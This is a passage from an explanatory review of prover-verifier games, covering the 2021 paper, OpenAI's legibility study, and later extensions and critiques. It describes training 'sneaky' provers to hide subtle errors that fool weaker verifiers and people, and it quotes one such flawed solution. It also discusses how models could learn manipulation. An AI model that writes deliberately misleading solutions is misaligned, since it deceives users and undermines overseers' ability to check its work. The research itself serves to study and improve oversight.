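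The second experiment also changed the schedule of updates. Training began with one verifier update per prover update. Whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 rounds in a row, the prover got an extra update per round, up to 15. Training could therefore end with the prover updating much more often than the verifier, close to what Hammond and Adam-Day later recommended. The stated purpose was to speed up the last stage of training, when a nearly robust protocol becomes fully robust.

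The networks learned a sensible protocol. When an image contained a blue plus, the plus consistently appeared at the same place in the view of one of the verifier's heads, which indicates that the message encoded its coordinates. When the plus was red, the prover directed the verifier to the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier usually rejected it.

### How much the scores show

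As a comparison, Anil and colleagues trained further pairs of networks in which the prover always argued for the correct answer. They attacked these cooperative verifiers in the same way. The scores below are those of the frozen verifiers:

| Task and attack | Recall, both kinds of training | "Precision", prover-verifier game | "Precision", cooperative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel, retrained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
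| Erasure channel, optimised messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, retrained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.0 |

The figures must be specificity, the share of "no" instances that the verifier correctly rejects, and the captions of the paper's two results tables use that word. The zeros cannot be precision, because half the instances in these tasks are "yes" instances and a recall of 1.0 means that the verifier accepts all of them. Even if it also accepts every "no" instance, its precision is 0.5. The cooperative verifiers thus accepted every "no" instance under attack, as one would expect if they had learned a private code. For the verifiers trained in the game, the mix-up makes little difference, because a specificity of 0.99 with perfect recall gives a precision of 1/1.01, also about 0.99.

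The two kinds of training produce very different results in both tasks, which is good evidence that making the prover argue for "yes" regardless of the truth changes what the verifier learns. The near-perfect scores alone are weaker evidence.

On the erasure channel, Anil and colleagues trained until the frozen verifier's precision and recall reached 1. Because a perfect score was the stopping condition, the result shows that training can reach such a verifier but not how reliably. The task is easy, since the prover has only 16 tokens to choose from and the ideal verifier just accepts one of them. Even so, the choice of Adam, a batch size of 2,000 and networks 100 units wide turned out to be crucial, which is not encouraging for harder problems.

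The attack with optimised messages raises a further problem on this task. The verifier sees only the token, so it can't distinguish an honest token 1 from one sent when the bit is 0. An attacker who could send anything would send token 1 every time and always succeed. The reported score is therefore possible only if the ban on false bits also applied during the attack. Anil and colleagues do not explain how they enforced the ban, or how they applied L-BFGS, which adjusts continuous numbers, to a choice among 16 separate tokens. If the attacker had to send a permitted token, there were only 15 options when the bit was 0, and trying them all would have shown whether any of them fooled the verifier.

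The FindThePlus scores come from the best of four training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, and from the checkpoint in that run at which the verifier best withstood optimised messages. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so somebody who trained one verifier and stopped at an arbitrary moment should expect less than the reported 0.99. The paper does not give the scores of the other three runs or the number of images attacked. The perfect score against a retrained prover is somewhat more robust, since the verifier reached it well before the selected checkpoint.

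A nearly exhaustive attack was also feasible on this task. The 32 numbers in the message affect the verifier only through eight shifts, two for each head. Because the classifier is linear, the contributions of the four heads add up, so an attacker could normally search for the worst position of each head separately. Trying 100 × 100 positions for each head would take 40,000 evaluations per image, which is little computation for a network this small. This search would have come close to measuring soundness on those images, whereas L-BFGS shows only that one local search usually failed.

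The experiments also lack a baseline verifier trained without a prover. Anil and colleagues hoped for a system more reliable than the verifier alone, but they compare it only with cooperative training. The omission matters for FindThePlus, where four magnified views might together cover most of the image. The paper doesn't report how often the verifier would be right if it chose for itself where to look. On the erasure channel, a verifier without messages can only guess, so the baseline isn't needed.

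## How later researchers used, extended and criticised the paper

Anil and colleagues posted a single version of their paper, on 27 August 2021, and its preprint record lists no conference or journal. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites it as an ICLR 2022 paper and links to OpenReview. ICLR also publishes rejected submissions there, so the link does not show that the conference accepted the paper. In 2024, OpenAI tested the idea on large language models.

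### From yes-or-no questions to worked solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained GPT-4-family models on grade-school maths problems. The prover writes a worked solution that ends in a number, and the verifier scores how likely the solution is to be correct. A program labels the solution correct or incorrect by comparing the final number with the known answer. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

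In the 2021 game, the correct label depended only on the input. A plus sign was red or blue regardless of the prover's message, and the conflict between prover and verifier came from the "no" instances. Maths problems have no such instances, because every problem has a correct solution. With these problems, the label depends on the prover's message, and a prover rewarded only for the verifier's approval could often get it by giving a correct solution.

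Kirchner and colleagues therefore create the conflict by randomly assigning the prover one of two roles. A "helpful" prover should write correct, convincing solutions, and a "sneaky" one should write incorrect, convincing solutions. One network plays both roles, and only the prompt differs. They prompt the sneaky prover to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out.

They also prove a counterpart of the 2021 theorem on verifier-first equilibria, with looser assumptions. The verifier may use any loss that is lowest only when its verdict is right. The prover's reward has to meet two conditions:

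- Any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that doesn't.
- Among solutions that fit the role, a more convincing one earns more.

A protocol is then complete and sound exactly when it belongs to a verifier-first equilibrium. Finite rewards also remove the ties that were a problem for the 2021 theorem, since a helpful prover still gains from a good proof when the sneaky prover cannot fool the verifier. But the proof by Kirchner and colleagues still assumes that a perfect verifier is available and that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. They acknowledge that real language models do not match the theorem's assumptions.

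Training runs in rounds, and both models restart from their initial weights in each round. The verifier first learns from solutions, half of them correct, written by the starting prover and the provers from earlier rounds. Reinforcement learning then trains the prover to write solutions that this verifier scores highly. Solutions that fool the verifier in one round therefore become part of its training data in the next. The verifier moves first within each round, but it learns from past attacks, whereas a true Stackelberg leader would anticipate the next one.

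### The reward that worked broke the theorem's rules

Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that follows the theorem closely. A solution that fitted the prover's role earned the verifier's score, and any other solution earned a fixed penalty. Training with this reward went poorly. They attribute this to helpful and sneaky solutions quickly drifting into different styles, which let the verifier identify the role from the style and ignore the maths. In support of this, a very small classifier could distinguish the two roles' solutions throughout training.

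The reward that worked best compares each solution's score with the average for a batch written for the same problem in the same role. For a helpful prover, it looks like this:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 above average | +0.5 |
| Incorrect | 0.5 above average | −0.5 |
| Correct or incorrect | Below average | −1 |

Here the helpful prover is penalized less for a convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing right one. The theorem's first condition forbids this. In the first round, the small classifier learned to distinguish the roles almost perfectly. By the last round it did little better than chance, so style no longer revealed the role. The comparison somewhat favors this reward, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of training data for it and reused that mix for the other reward.

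A third version dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, which is the closest match to the 2021 prover's aim. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but a small pilot study found no significant change in how accurately people could judge the solutions.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new provers that played only the sneaky role and counting the training steps they needed to find an exploit. The number of steps rose over five rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. Like those in the 2021 paper, these tests do not establish soundness, and Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks far from complete.

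When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Both results fit the 2021 paper's requirement that the verifier be neither too strong nor too weak, although badly chosen training settings could also explain them.

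Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. For comparison, they trained a prover only to get the right answer. This prover was the most accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

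People checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds of the game went on. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths. The main result is that writing for a small model made the solutions easier for people to check, even though nobody had trained the prover on human judgements of clarity.

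The prover trained with the game was less accurate than the one trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the figures at 60% and 80% respectively. OpenAI reports that the game kept half of the improvement that training only on correctness made over the starting model, which would imply a starting accuracy of roughly 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the shortfall a "legibility tax". They think they may have overestimated it, because the prover had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to explain it.

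The evidence is weaker for the claim in Kirchner and colleagues' abstract that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. It comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have produced the same decline. Kirchner and colleagues themselves call the pilot potentially flawed. The later sneaky solutions do look harder to catch. In one, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three. Every later step is correct, and the final answer is that each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

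Kirchner and colleagues' method, like the 2021 game, needs problems with known answers, and they tested it on only one fairly easy dataset. They labelled solutions by the final number alone, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct. They did not test whether the legibility carries over to other domains.

OpenAI predicts in its summary that such methods will be "instrumental" in building trustworthy systems, but the summary describes an experiment on models without extensive post-training (the later training that turns a language model into a product) and mentions no use in a deployed model.

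### Separating the solver from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and a second could make the reasoning legible. Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, built such a system in February 2026. They first train a "solver" for correctness and freeze it. A "translator" then rewrites the solver's solution so a verifier can check it.

The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and argue for it convincingly. The sneaky translator sees the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. Kim and Lee prove that a verifier-first equilibrium of this game corresponds exactly to a faithful translator with a complete and sound protocol.

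Completeness is less demanding here than in OpenAI's version, where the prover had to solve every problem. The solver may now make mistakes, but the verifier must accept a translation whenever its answer is correct. Ideally, the verifier also rejects translations of wrong answers, so the user finds out about the mistakes. The theorem again relies on a perfect verifier.

For their experiments, Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, as the solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. On 1,024 grade-school maths problems, they measured these accuracies:

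| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The legibility tax has almost vanished, but the design nearly guarantees this, since a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would also keep all of its accuracy. Evidence on the more important question, whether the translations are easier to check, is limited. The sneaky translator needed more training steps in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not run a study with people.

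The 22.3% figure may also overstate the tax, because the solver could reason at length before the translator wrote anything, while the ordinary prover had no separate space for reasoning. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference could be another main cause of the gap.

Like OpenAI, Kim and Lee use a different reward in their experiments from the one in their theory. In the theorem, a faithful translator receives a reward for being convincing even when the solver is wrong. In training, they reverse the sign in those cases, so the translator is penalised for an unusually convincing defence of a mistake.

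### Letting the verifier ask questions

Hammond and Adam-Day's theoretical objections concern the one-message format, which they also compared with other protocols in experiments. In one of their own protocols, the verifier questions a prover over several rounds, and in another it questions two provers that can't communicate with each other.

Hammond and Adam-Day's first task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten points each are the same apart from the labelling of the points. Only the protocol with several rounds and one prover clearly helped. It lets the verifier pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for its match in the other, which the one-message format rules out. They suggest that debate and the two-prover protocol did not help because this strategy is harder to learn with more than one prover.

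The experiment shows that questioning was easier to learn than one-message proofs in this set-up, but it doesn't show that the problem requires questioning. A prover could in principle list every pair of matching points in a single long message, and the verifier could then check the connections.

The second task was to decide whether a Python program meets a written specification. Hammond and Adam-Day had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of each pair of solutions to coding problems, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o models acted as provers and GPT-4o-mini models as verifiers. After eight rounds of training, every protocol modestly outperformed a verifier trained alone. The 2021 experiments did not include this baseline. The two questioning protocols gained the most, at around 11%.

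Part of that gain came from a weak baseline. Training used only the conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly. The lone verifier accepted few programs at first, and this selection made it accept even fewer. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true labels, the lone verifier's average accuracy rose considerably, while the protocols' averages changed little, some up and some down. But under every protocol, the correction reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts.

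### Training a model to mislead

Hammond and Adam-Day warn that prover-verifier games train a powerful prover to at least partly mislead a weaker verifier. A model that learns to persuade other models might also learn to manipulate people.

The worry applies to OpenAI's set-up because the helpful and sneaky provers share their weights. Anyone who released the helpful prover would also release a model trained to hide errors, and a different prompt might be enough to make it do so. The main finding suggests that clarity for a small verifier carries over to people. If so, deception might too, as the flawed pilot suggests.

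Using separate networks for the two roles would reduce this risk, because a developer could keep the sneaky prover private. It might also improve accuracy, since Kirchner and colleagues suspect that sharing weights made the helpful prover worse towards the end of each round. They also propose a legitimate use for the sneaky prover's solutions, which is to train models that look for errors.

### Guarantees at the time of use

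A learned verifier can have flaws that nobody has found. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training only the prover. A person writes the verifier as an ordinary program and proves that it is sound. The paper's example is finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which has very short proofs. To prove that 3 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 21, the prover can show that 3 divides both and that 3 × 21 − 2 × 30 = 3. Any number that divides both 30 and 21 must also divide 3 × 21 − 2 × 30, so it cannot be larger than 3.

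Their small model gave the right answer 98.8% of the time after learning from records of accepted proofs, but it proved its answer only 60.3% of the time. When the records also included intermediate steps, it proved its answer 96.7% of the time. The remaining failures reduce completeness but not soundness, since the verifier does not depend on what the model has learned. The method only works if someone can write the verifier, and nobody knows how to do that for many of the tasks that motivated the 2021 paper, such as checking code against an informal specification.

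By September 2026, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc had described prover-verifier games as mainly "a training device" for making outputs easier to check. Their own protocol helps a person decide whether to accept a particular answer from a trained model. The person makes a series of small checks, each with a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim.

Such guarantees can require many checks. Suppose a conference schedule has 100 requirements, and a reviewer checks them at random and carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. If only one requirement is violated, each check has a 0.9% chance of catching it. The reviewer needs 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, while a reviewer who never made mistakes could check each requirement just once.

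Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also had existing models question each other without further training. On difficult science questions, the verifier Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only answers that the prover never changed. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a useful sign that an answer was correct. A stronger pair did better on the same exam, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the verifier, accepted 74% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

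Whether game training would prevent this kind of breakdown on hard problems is an open question. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets that could help answer it, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked where many of the flawed solutions go wrong, so researchers can test whether a judge who rejects a solution has found the actual error. The yes-or-no judgements in OpenAI's study could not show this.
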